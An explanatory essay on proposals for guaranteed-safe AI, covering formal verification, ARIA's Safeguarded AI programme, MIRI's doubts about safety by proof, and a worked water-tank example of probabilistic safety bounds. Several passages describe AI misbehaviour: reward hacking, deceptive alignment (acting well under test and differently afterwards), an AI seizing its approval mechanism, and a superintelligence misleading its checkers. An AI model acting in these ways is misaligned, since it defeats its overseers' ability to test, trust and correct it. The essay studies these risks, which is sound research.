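# Guaranteed-safe AI proposals and MIRI's doubts about safety by proof

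## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which engineers describe a system in a formal language and prove mathematically that the system, as described, has a stated property in every case the description covers. Chip designers were routinely using automatic provers by 2000 (Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably safe systems*, 2023). Between 2022 and 2025, several researchers proposed extending the method to advanced AI, so that people would use a powerful system only where a machine-checked proof established a limit on the harm it could do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals guaranteed safe (GS) AI.

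The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK government agency that funds ambitious research it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for many years did its own mathematical work on the safety of advanced AI. By the time ARIA's programme started, MIRI had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to succeed before dangerous AI arrived.

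### Tests and proofs

A test runs a system on particular inputs and checks whether the results are correct. A programmer can test a routine that sorts numbers on an empty list, a list already in order and a million random lists, and each success is some evidence that the routine works. But there are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, a figure with 97 digits, so nobody will ever test them all.

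A proof starts from the routine's code. The prover first writes a specification, which for software usually pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The prover then looks for an invariant, a condition that holds when the routine starts and that every step preserves. Once the prover has shown both, the condition must hold after one step, then after two, and so on for any number of steps, whatever the length and contents of the list.

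TimSort, a widely used sorting routine, shows how much the difference can matter. Tim Peters wrote it in 2002 for the programming language Python. It later became the default in Java and on Android phones, and billions of devices came to depend on it. In 2013, a group at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and several partners tried to prove TimSort correct. Two of the researchers, de Gouw and de Boer, explain that they failed because TimSort was broken.

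TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, keeps a record of their lengths, and merges runs as it goes. Its designers intended every run on the record to be longer than the next two combined. Lengths that follow this rule grow very fast from the newest run to the oldest, so even an enormous list should leave only a few runs waiting, and the program reserved little memory for the record. But the routine that enforced the rule checked only the last three runs. Suppose the record is 200, 140, 40, 30, which follows the rule, and a run of 50 arrives. Since 40 is less than 30 + 50, the routine merges the 40 with the 30, and the record becomes 200, 140, 70, 50. The last three runs now pass, because 140 is more than 70 + 50, so the routine moves on even though 200 is less than 140 + 70. With enough violations of this kind, the record outgrows its memory and the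 program crashes.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose this. The smallest list that triggers the crash has 67,108,864 entries, according to dj3500, a user of the programming-contest site Codeforces. The CWI group found the bug by working backwards from the point where their proof failed, which showed them what kind of list to build. They then changed the routine to check the last four runs and verified the new version with KeY, a proof tool for Java. The proof took more than two million inference steps, and the researchers had to guide it by hand at thousands of points.

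According to the abstract of *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), the group verified only that the repaired version was free of this bug. A routine that returned its input unchanged would also be free of the bug, but it would not sort anything. A proof establishes only the property in the specification, under the assumptions in the description.

### Finding a proof and checking one

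The TimSort proof was laborious to produce, but checking a finished proof is far easier. Factoring a large number gives the simplest illustration of why. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for the factors, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two 135-digit factors of one of these numbers, the 270-digit RSA-896, after finding them with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026).

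Anyone with a computer can confirm the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors. Part of the check can be done on paper, because the last six digits of a product depend only on the last six digits of the numbers being multiplied. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, whose product is 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269391.

Nobody has proved that finding the factors must be much harder than checking them, though it is by every published method. Rumours that an AI company had a fast method circulated in November 2026, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. The general question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check also has a quick way of finding them is known as P versus NP, and Eisele lists it as still open in December 2026. This uncertainty is not a problem for formal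 verification. Although a fast way of factoring would break much of today's encryption, a fast way of finding proofs would make verification easier.

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof by blind search soon becomes hopeless. Checking a proof is easier, because it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

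This is why one can accept a proof from an untrusted source. The factors of RSA-896 would be just as correct if a thief had sent them or someone had guessed them. Similarly, if the checker is sound, even a clever supplier cannot get a false theorem accepted. George Necula applied the idea in practice in a 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to AI on a large scale, letting an AI system write both the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

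The recipient of a proof still has to trust the checker and the choice of theorem. A hostile supplier may find a flaw in the checker. Even a valid proof can do harm by inspiring false confidence if its theorem is subtly different from the one the recipient needed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of aims for ARIA's programme, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will be needed mainly in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

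Proof assistants are designed to make the checker easier to trust. They are programs for writing proofs in a form that a machine can check, and well-known examples include Lean, Isabelle and Coq. For convenience, they also suggest steps, fill in routine arguments and run automatic searches. Mistakes in these features waste time, but users don't need to trust them because every step goes through a small central program, often called the kernel, that only applies the rules of logic. A mistake in the kernel could let a false theorem through, so designers keep it small enough for people to inspect. By Tegmark and Omohundro's count, mathematicians had checked more than 100,000 theorems in Lean by 2023.

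A kernel may also be useful for training AI. Developers often reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, argued in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a kernel is much harder to cheat, because the model must prove its code correct "for all cases – not just test cases". This is an advantage, but a model could still satisfy a badly written specification in a way nobody wanted.

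### Alignment, and why tests may mislead

A sorting routine does its whole job inside a computer, but an AI system that balances a power grid or designs medicines acts on the world, so its safety depends on what happens to people. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard. Designers have to express a goal formally, commonly as a score for the system to maximise, and what they express tends to differ from what they meant. Even when they get the goal right, the system may not adopt it. If its score comes from human approval, for instance, the surest way to a high score may be to seize control of the mechanism that records approval. The stakes rise as systems become more capable, because the more intelligent party has the advantage in a conflict of interests, as a chess grandmaster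 does over a novice.

Developers look for such faults mainly by testing, which includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Testing finds many faults but misses others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Tests can support a numerical claim about safety, but only for conditions like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The standard statistical bound is a little weaker, because a car that fails with probability p in each mile has a (1 − p)^1,000,000 chance of a clean record, which falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about three in a million. Neither figure would still be reliable if human drivers grew used to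 the cars and started to drive more aggressively around them.

Testing has further problems when a system is more capable than its testers, because the system may find courses of action that no tester thought of trying. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, argues from this that testing will not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI, and cites programs that play the board game Go far better than any human but still have surprising weaknesses. The system may also recognise that it is being tested, since any test differs in some respects from real use. It could then behave well during the test and differently afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out by testing alone. A well-aligned system and a deceptive one would both pass, so a pass does little to distinguish them.

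A proof of safety, if one were possible, would not depend on the system revealing its true behaviour during testing. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made this case early on in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He argued that formal verification could rule out bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, whatever its cause, and called it "qualitatively different from the usual game of debugging whack-a-mole". But he noted that it rules out such behaviour only relative to the formal specification.

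Most of the difficulty comes from that condition. For TimSort, the description was the program text and the unwanted event was a crash. For an AI system acting in the world, the description has to include the relevant parts of the world, and the unwanted event is harm. GS AI therefore has three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Researchers must also decide what to verify. Dalrymple granted in 2023 that nobody may ever be able to verify a fully general AI, and suggested using such an AI to produce solutions that people could then certify.

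### The proposals in order

- December 2022: the Open Agency Architecture, davidad
- September 2023: *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro
- February 2024: ARIA's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024)
- May 2024: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues
- November 2025 to May 2026: the Safeguarded AI programme's change of course

MIRI doubted that technical work could succeed in time. Since then, well-known researchers and a government agency have put years of effort and public money into obtaining safety guarantees. Does this renewed work count against MIRI's judgment, or do its results so far support that judgment?

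## What did MIRI say about safety by proof?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem, which researchers now call alignment. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Early on, MIRI saw proof as a remedy for one particular danger.

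### Why proof appealed to MIRI

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own program many times, and every rewrite might damage the goals its designers had given it. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 rewrites, it is about 1 in 22,000. More careful testing would raise the 99.9 per cent figure, but the risk would still accumulate with each rewrite.

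In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, quotes a 2005 message by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that the main attraction of proof was that a very long proof is as reliable as a short one, provided the axioms are consistent. Proof did not offer certainty, because the axioms might turn out to be inconsistent. But an AI that rewrote itself only after proving each change harmless would run one shared risk, that its logic or its checker was unsound, instead of a separate risk for each of 10,000 changes. Yudkowsky's model was chip design, where no known algorithm could prove a processor correct unaided within the age of the universe, but engineers managed it by choosing the intermediate theorems themselves and having a machine verify the result. He hoped that an AI with a human mathematician's skill could do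 the same for its own code.

Muehlhauser thought that when Yudkowsky spoke of provability, he probably meant proofs about an AI's structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. The AI would prove that its next version had the same goals, but not that the goals were good or what would happen when it pursued them.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle even to this narrower theorem. An AI that relies on its successor's proofs needs to know, for any statement A, that if the successor proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem rules this out when the two use the same logic, because a system that can prove "if I can prove A, then A is true" can also prove A. If it could prove that conditional for every A, it would also prove every falsehood.

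MIRI's staff described a partial way round the problem in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), a public question session. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had devised logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner that uses this method can hold a weaker belief about itself, roughly that if its future self is confident of A, then A is probably true. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, called the result exciting but said it was one step towards understanding good reasoning, not a tool for aligning actual systems.

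MIRI also had some practical experience with proof software. In 2016 it was trying to build a small simulated world in HOL, a formal language for higher-order logic. The world would contain a reasoner that could read the world's source code and use HOL to reason about the world and itself. The staff wanted to find out what went wrong when they put the pieces together.

### The limits MIRI saw

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a Friendly AI would have a more than 90 per cent chance of turning out badly, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky thought MIRI was using mathematics to escape uncertainty. He replied that a proof of stable goals would not guarantee safety, because most goals that look sensible at first glance would be fatal if an AI kept to them perfectly.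 He thought most of the safety had to come from choosing the right theorem to prove. He considered this task hard but finite, and wrote that he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if he had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

Muehlhauser made a similar case in 2013 with an example from cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also factor large numbers. Cryptographers call such systems provably secure, but Muehlhauser gave several reasons why the name misleads. Rabin's proof depends on the unproved assumption that factoring is hard. The formal definition of security may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system would be much easier to break if an attacker tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring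 a computer's power consumption. Finally, the proof may be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme, and the proof was found to contain an error.

Proof assistants have since made errors in proofs much less likely, but they do not help with specification. Muehlhauser expected specification to be harder for AI than for encryption, because defining friendliness involves a lot of philosophy, and people are "notoriously bad at philosophy".

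Even so, MIRI in 2013 regarded proof as necessary for safety, though far from sufficient. Muehlhauser wrote that an AI MIRI had proved correct might work, but that one it had not proved correct "definitely won't work". He added that developers might not have to verify a whole system, and might design only its top layer of control with proofs in mind. He also said that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people misunderstood it. He could find no instance of Yudkowsky using it, though a reader later sent him a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had written "provably correct Friendly AI".

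By 2016 the staff were putting less weight on proof. When someone asked during the question session what MIRI would do if it found and proved the right strategy for building Friendly AI, Bourgon, then chief operating officer, answered that MIRI was not looking for "proven" solutions, which seemed unrealistic. In reply to another question, one of Bourgon's colleagues said that the staff did not generally think about proving an AI friendly at all. The colleague said the main challenges were "ones of design rather than verification", because nobody knew which properties an aligned system should have. One could probably prove some statistical facts about a realistic system, such as that a component's error rate vanishes under certain assumptions, but the colleague said it was not clear how useful this would be.

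This objection matters for the later revival because faster proof methods help little when researchers do not know what to prove.

### The turn away from technical work

Developers build most modern AI with gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. They do not design the network's inner workings and find it hard to work out afterwards what the numbers mean. In 2017, MIRI began looking for another way to build capable AI, one that would let people follow the system's thinking. It kept most of this research private.

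In a December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) reported that Soares thought the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the underlying theory was flawed, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly. Slow progress was part of the trouble. Soares reasoned that alignment researchers have a deadline, so they should drop a project that moves too slowly even if it might eventually succeed.

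The 2017 project involved a great deal of engineering, and Soares's account does not describe an attempt to prove an AI safe. The project's failure was not a failure of MIRI's earlier mathematical programme, and mathematical work continued alongside it. In the same update, MIRI named Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism among its most interesting public work of the year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered, a problem for anyone who models the real world.

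The following September, Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, put a proposal for safety by proof to Yudkowsky, who gave his opinion of it. Omohundro argued that existing formal languages could describe physics, computer hardware and learning algorithms. An early AI prover could also find proofs for 56 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath library. He concluded that people could set limits on an AI's behaviour that ruled out danger but still allowed useful work, and then build hardware that ran an AI program only after checking a proof that it would stay within those limits.

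Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove. One could prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but rounding errors were not what would kill people. He saw no way to conclude from facts about a huge array of numbers what the system was trying to do in the outside world. A more readable kind of AI would still have this problem, because the concepts it learned would not exactly match human concepts or reality.

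Omohundro replied that the proofs should be about behaviour. To prove that a robot butler stays at home, engineers would need a formal description of its location and the property's boundaries, and a model of its hardware and software. That theorem would have a definite meaning, but staying on the property is a much simpler condition than doing no harm, and Omohundro admitted that he was not sure how to constrain an AI's use of language. He was optimistic mainly because he thought that many of the most valuable uses of AI would not require anything like an unrestricted agent. Yudkowsky thought that such uses would not be enough to save the world.

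In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

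Bourgon also reported a poll from the autumn of 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. The median answer was 9 years, which points to 2032. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52. MIRI's argument that alignment will come too late also depends on how long alignment will take, and the update gives no figure for that.

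### Three claims about proof and time

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they answer "No." They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle". Even if one were possible, they would not insist on it, because it would probably cost too much and they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare the present situation to a car heading for a cliff, not to a car with faulty seatbelts.

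One could sum up MIRI's position as "proof-based safety cannot arrive in time", but MIRI has not said this. Its statements about time concern alignment research as a whole, and its statements about proof mostly concern what a proof can establish. The summary also runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- The in-principle claim: a literal proof that a superintelligence will behave well is probably impossible even in principle.
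- The timing claim: the technical understanding that alignment requires is very unlikely to arrive before dangerous AI does.
- The evasion claim: plans for safe, limited AI either leave out the capable AI they need or include it with the alignment problem still unsolved inside.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the in-principle claim in the supplement, on the grounds that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that description may be wrong. They give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes a computer's memory through an electrical effect missing from the circuit diagram. Critics outside MIRI have raised similar doubts. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that predictions about real systems are always estimates, never guarantees.

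Read strictly, the in-principle claim is hard to dispute, and supporters of GS AI largely accept it. They promise a bound on harm relative to a stated world model, which is less than a literal proof of good behaviour. The claim is therefore compatible with both their proposals and the existence of verified programs. Its practical importance depends on how often careful models are wrong in ways that matter. It would be a serious objection to GS AI if verified systems kept failing through physical effects that their designers had left out, but a technicality if verified limits held up over a long record of use.

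In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that first appeared in 2022, Yudkowsky says that none of his argument is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. This need not conflict with the in-principle claim about proof, because the essay is about alignment, and an AI could be aligned without anyone having a proof of it. Yudkowsky says he is not asking for "provable" alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one crucial task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cares what method achieves it. MIRI had said in 2013 that an unproved system would definitely fail, but by 2022 Yudkowsky was pessimistic about meeting even a far lower standard than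 proof.

The timing claim is the one MIRI adopted as an organisation, though its staff did not all hold it with the same confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence. Others had more hope for technical work. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, objected to the strategy in a footnote to the 2024 update. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term lay in research, and wanted it to do more technical work on questions such as safety standards. She did not say whether she thought alignment could arrive in time.

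Several commenters on the update challenged the forecast. One thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they had been using the wrong concepts. Newton and Darwin also changed their fields in ways that few people saw coming. These examples show that sudden progress is possible, but they are all successes, and a fair estimate would also have to include the problems on which clever people made no breakthrough.

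MIRI's own research has produced both quick progress and failure. In 2015, Soares named five open problems and said he would be thrilled to see serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant, who had the idea for logical induction while walking to work, made serious progress on at least two of them within about a year. The project that MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed three years later. During the 2016 session, a staff member said that mathematical insight is "notoriously difficult to predict", which is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either success or failure. Another commenter on the 2024 update had argued in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now suspected it was overconfident about how hard the problem was. The commenter still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, and thought that was enough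 to justify a pause in AI development.

To refute the timing claim, researchers would need a safety method that works on the most capable systems before those systems become dangerous. A verified sorting routine or power-grid controller would be useful, but it would count against the claim only to the extent that the verification method could plausibly extend to those systems. The claim would gain support if AI kept becoming more capable while safety methods worked only on much simpler systems. One commenter warned that most people could not tell real progress on alignment from fake progress, so the evidence may be difficult to interpret. A long delay in the arrival of dangerous AI would not settle the matter if governments had caused it by agreeing to the halt that MIRI wants.

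Yudkowsky makes the evasion claim in MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a developer who builds only weak, safe AI achieves little, because someone else will build a dangerous one a few months or years later. Someone therefore has to use AI for a task large enough to prevent this, which he calls a pivotal use. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An AI that could do this would have to act in a complicated and hostile environment and would be powerful enough to be dangerous if it were not aligned. Yudkowsky says nobody has found a pivotal use for an AI too weak to be dangerous, and he does not think one exists.

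In 2021 he applied similar reasoning to plans in which people check an AI's work. He argued that if people understand every output well enough to approve it, the AI is not doing anything powerful enough to help. If the outputs are designs for new proteins or molecular machines, people cannot reliably tell what the designs will do. They also could not rely on the AI's explanations, because an untrustworthy superintelligence could mislead or manipulate them. A machine-checked proof avoids part of this problem, but someone still has to write down what makes a protein safe. Soares later raised related doubts about Dalrymple's plan.

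The best evidence against the evasion claim would be a specific task that matters on this scale, with a specification people can write and a result they can check without trusting the AI that produced it. The claim would look stronger if every task researchers managed to verify left other developers as free as before to build something dangerous. It also assumes that stopping those developers requires AI. If governments agreed to halt development of more powerful systems, as MIRI has urged since 2023, nobody would need a pivotal use, and a verified AI of limited ability could be valuable for the work it did.

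## What exactly does a quantitative safety guarantee promise?

Supporters of GS AI are trying to prove something much narrower than the good behaviour of a superintelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, describes the form their theorem would take. The theorem would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A water tank is a simple example of how these fit together.

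Suppose a computer controls the drain of a tank, and an overflow would flood the room below. The world model describes how the water level changes from hour to hour, given what the controller does. The safety specification requires the probability of an overflow within 24 hours to be at most 0.001. The verifier establishes that the controller keeps within this limit in the modelled tank and produces a proof certificate that others can check.

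Engineers can state some useful properties of a program without a world model, such as that a small change to an image should not change how the program classifies it. That property concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. But Dalrymple points out in ARIA's 2024 programme thesis that no property of this kind amounts to physical safety. An overflow happens in the tank, so a theorem about overflows has to include a description of the tank.

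### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues want such theorems because a test supports a claim only about conditions like those tested. The ARIA thesis makes the point by comparing three rules for deciding when to release a system:

- Evaluation: put a finite set of questions to the model, sample its answers, and release it if at most p per cent are unsafe.
- Red-teaming: ask skilled, trusted users to provoke unsafe answers, and release the model if they find none.
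- Guarantee: release the system only if, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent.

Under the first two rules, users can still try prompts that no tester thought of. They also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, and there are even more ways to do this than there are prompts. Dalrymple and colleagues add that some users will be hostile and may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

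*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) compares advanced AI with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Ammann argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe if those systems exceed some threshold of risk or capability.

These are good reasons to think that tests alone cannot justify a claim about every plausible condition, but they do not show that proofs can. Someone would still have to describe all the plausible conditions and then find a system that stays within the limit in each of them. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people thought this either impossible or too slow to be worth the effort, and said this was why so few researchers were working on it.

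### The guarantee as a formula

In mathematical notation, the guarantee is:

P(H | π) ≤ ε for every P in K

- π (pi) is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. For the tank, this is the rule for opening and closing the drain.
- H is the defined harm. It consists of every possible history, over a stated period, in which the harm occurs.
- P is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible history when the system follows π.
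- K is the credal set, which contains every distribution that the evidence leaves open.
- ε (epsilon) is the limit on risk, here 0.001.

H has to consist of whole histories because a check on the final state could miss an earlier failure. If the tank overflowed at noon and the level was back to normal by midnight, a check at midnight would find nothing wrong. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, gives the more general reason that an AI judged only by the final outcome may use any means to reach it.

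He also explains why the AI should have a fixed target instead of being told to make success as likely as possible. In an uncertain world, an AI can nearly always make an outcome a little more likely by gaining more power. He therefore suggests capping the score for success at a reasonable probability, such as 98 per cent, so that the AI gains nothing by pushing the probability higher.

H can cover much more than an overflow. In an example from the ARIA thesis, H occurs if the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed, in the same circumstances, had the AI done nothing. The limit on the probability of H is one in ten thousand. Under this definition, the AI is not responsible for an injury that a storm would have caused anyway. Benefits do not offset harm, so H still occurs if the AI saves ten people but injures one who would otherwise have been safe. Ammann's 2026 statement of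 aims for the programme keeps this comparison with doing nothing.

### The tank, hour by hour

The water in a real tank can stand at infinitely many levels. To make the problem manageable, engineers group them into normal, high and overflowing. Suppose they establish the following facts about the tank under this particular controller:

- The tank starts at a normal level.
- In any hour that begins at normal, the level becomes high with probability at most 0.02.
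- In any hour that begins at high, the tank overflows with probability at most 0.001, and otherwise returns to normal.

These limits hold whatever happened earlier in the day. To overflow in a given hour, the tank must become high in the hour before, with probability at most 0.02, and then overflow from that state, with probability at most 0.001. The probability of an overflow in that hour is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002.

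The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events influence one another. Over 24 hours, the risk of overflow is therefore at most 24 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00048, which is within the limit of 0.001. This bound is slightly higher than necessary, because the tank cannot overflow in the first hour or be high for two hours in a row. The highest risk consistent with the facts is about 0.00045.

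A certificate for this result could be a risk score for every situation. An overflowing tank scores 1. With t hours left, a normal tank scores 0.00002 × t and a high tank scores 0.001 + 0.00002 × t. The checker has to confirm that the average score after the next hour is never greater than the current score.

With 24 hours left, a normal tank scores 0.00048. An hour later its score will be 0.00046 if it is still normal or 0.00146 if it is high, so the average will be at most 0.98 × 0.00046 + 0.02 × 0.00146 = 0.00048. The check also succeeds for a high tank and for any number of hours left. Because the average score never rises and every overflow brings the score to 1, the probability of an overflow cannot exceed the starting score of 0.00048.

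Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists certificates based on such scores among those that ARIA's proof language might support. The scores for three water levels are easy to write by hand. Writing them by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network would be hopeless, and Ammann's statement of aims proposes training another neural network to supply them. As with any certificate, checking it would not require trusting its source.

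### Why a set of distributions?

The facts about the tank fit more than one distribution. "At most 0.02" allows a probability of 0.02 in every hour, 0.01 in every hour, or one that changes through the day. K contains all of these possibilities, and the calculation covers them all.

Ammann distinguishes uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about which probabilities apply. Someone rolling a fair die knows that each face has a one-in-six chance, but not which face will come up. If the die is loaded in an unknown way, they do not know the probabilities either. Researchers often call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

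Suppose the engineers discover that the tank's inlet valve may be worn. A worn valve raises the probability that the level becomes high from 0.02 to 0.1 an hour, and the risk of an overflow within 24 hours from about 0.00045 to about 0.0021, twice the limit. The engineers could guess how likely wear is and take a weighted average of the two risks, but whether the controller passes would then depend on their guess. If they guess 10 per cent, the average risk is about 0.0006 and it passes. If they guess 40 per cent, the average is about 0.0011 and it fails.

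With a credal set, the engineers would put both cases into K, and the controller would fail because it exceeds the limit in one of them. They could inspect the valve and, if it was sound, remove the worn case from K. If they had good records showing that 10 per cent of such valves were worn, they could reasonably use that figure instead. The modelling framework ARIA is funding is meant to handle both kinds of uncertainty, so engineers can use probabilities where they have evidence for them and sets otherwise.

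However, a larger set gives a weaker bound. If the engineers didn't know how often the level became high, K would have to include the case where it did so at every opportunity. The tank would then be high every other hour, and the risk would be about 0.012, twelve times the limit. If they also didn't know how often a high tank overflowed, the best bound they could prove would be 1, which is correct but useless.

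This is the main point in dispute between Ammann and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and who was offered co-authorship. Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving the actual temperature, and that bound may be all a safety proof needs. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that it was "risible" to claim that researchers could find such bounds that were both correct and informative. He called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair so soon after the paper, since ARIA and others were already funding projects that would test the idea.

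A reader of Dalrymple's 2023 list similarly doubted that the method could work even in principle, because an AI acting in the world could face far too many situations to check. Dalrymple answered that grouping situations can give correct bounds in a finite time, even when there are infinitely many of them. A model like the tank's, with a range of probabilities for each step, is called an interval Markov decision process. Dalrymple conceded that the bounds might be too weak to justify using a system. He said that in that case nobody would release it, and "the failure is a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for a sudden and uncontrollable rise in an AI's abilities. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, and thought that powerful AI would have to help find the proofs.

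The tank example therefore shows that the method is sound, which few critics dispute, but it gives no evidence that anyone can find a useful bound for a system as complicated as an economy or a hospital.

### Which levels give a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much assurance it offers. The lowest level for world models has no explicit model, only assumptions about the world that are implicit in the AI's training data. Higher levels include learned simulators that people cannot inspect, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws.

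Specifications also vary in how explicit they are. Developers may have none, or write rules in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Ammann objects that it is not entirely clear how such a list affects what the model does, whereas different people can audit a formal specification.

The verifier's level determines what kind of claim the developers can make:

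| Verifier level | Result for the tank |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 5 | Test results, from more or less thorough testing |
| 6 and 7 | An estimate that approaches a correct bound as the computation continues |
| 8 and 9 | A proof that the risk is at most 0.00048 |

Levels 1 to 5 are ordinary testing, which can reveal little about rare events, as the tank example shows. Even with a worn valve, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the tank would run for 1,000 days without an overflow. To be 95 per cent confident that the daily risk was below 0.001, engineers would need about 3,000 days without an overflow, or more than eight years. They could simulate those days much faster, but they would have to give the simulator a definite probability for each step, so a million simulated days with a sound valve would not measure the risk with a worn one.

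At Levels 6 and 7, the developers have a proof that their method will eventually give a correct bound. Ammann warns that they cannot fully trust the figure they have at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have covered a group of cases where harm is likely. If they also know how fast the method converges, they can work out how long to run it. The formula requires a proof of the bound itself, which they have only at Levels 8 and 9.

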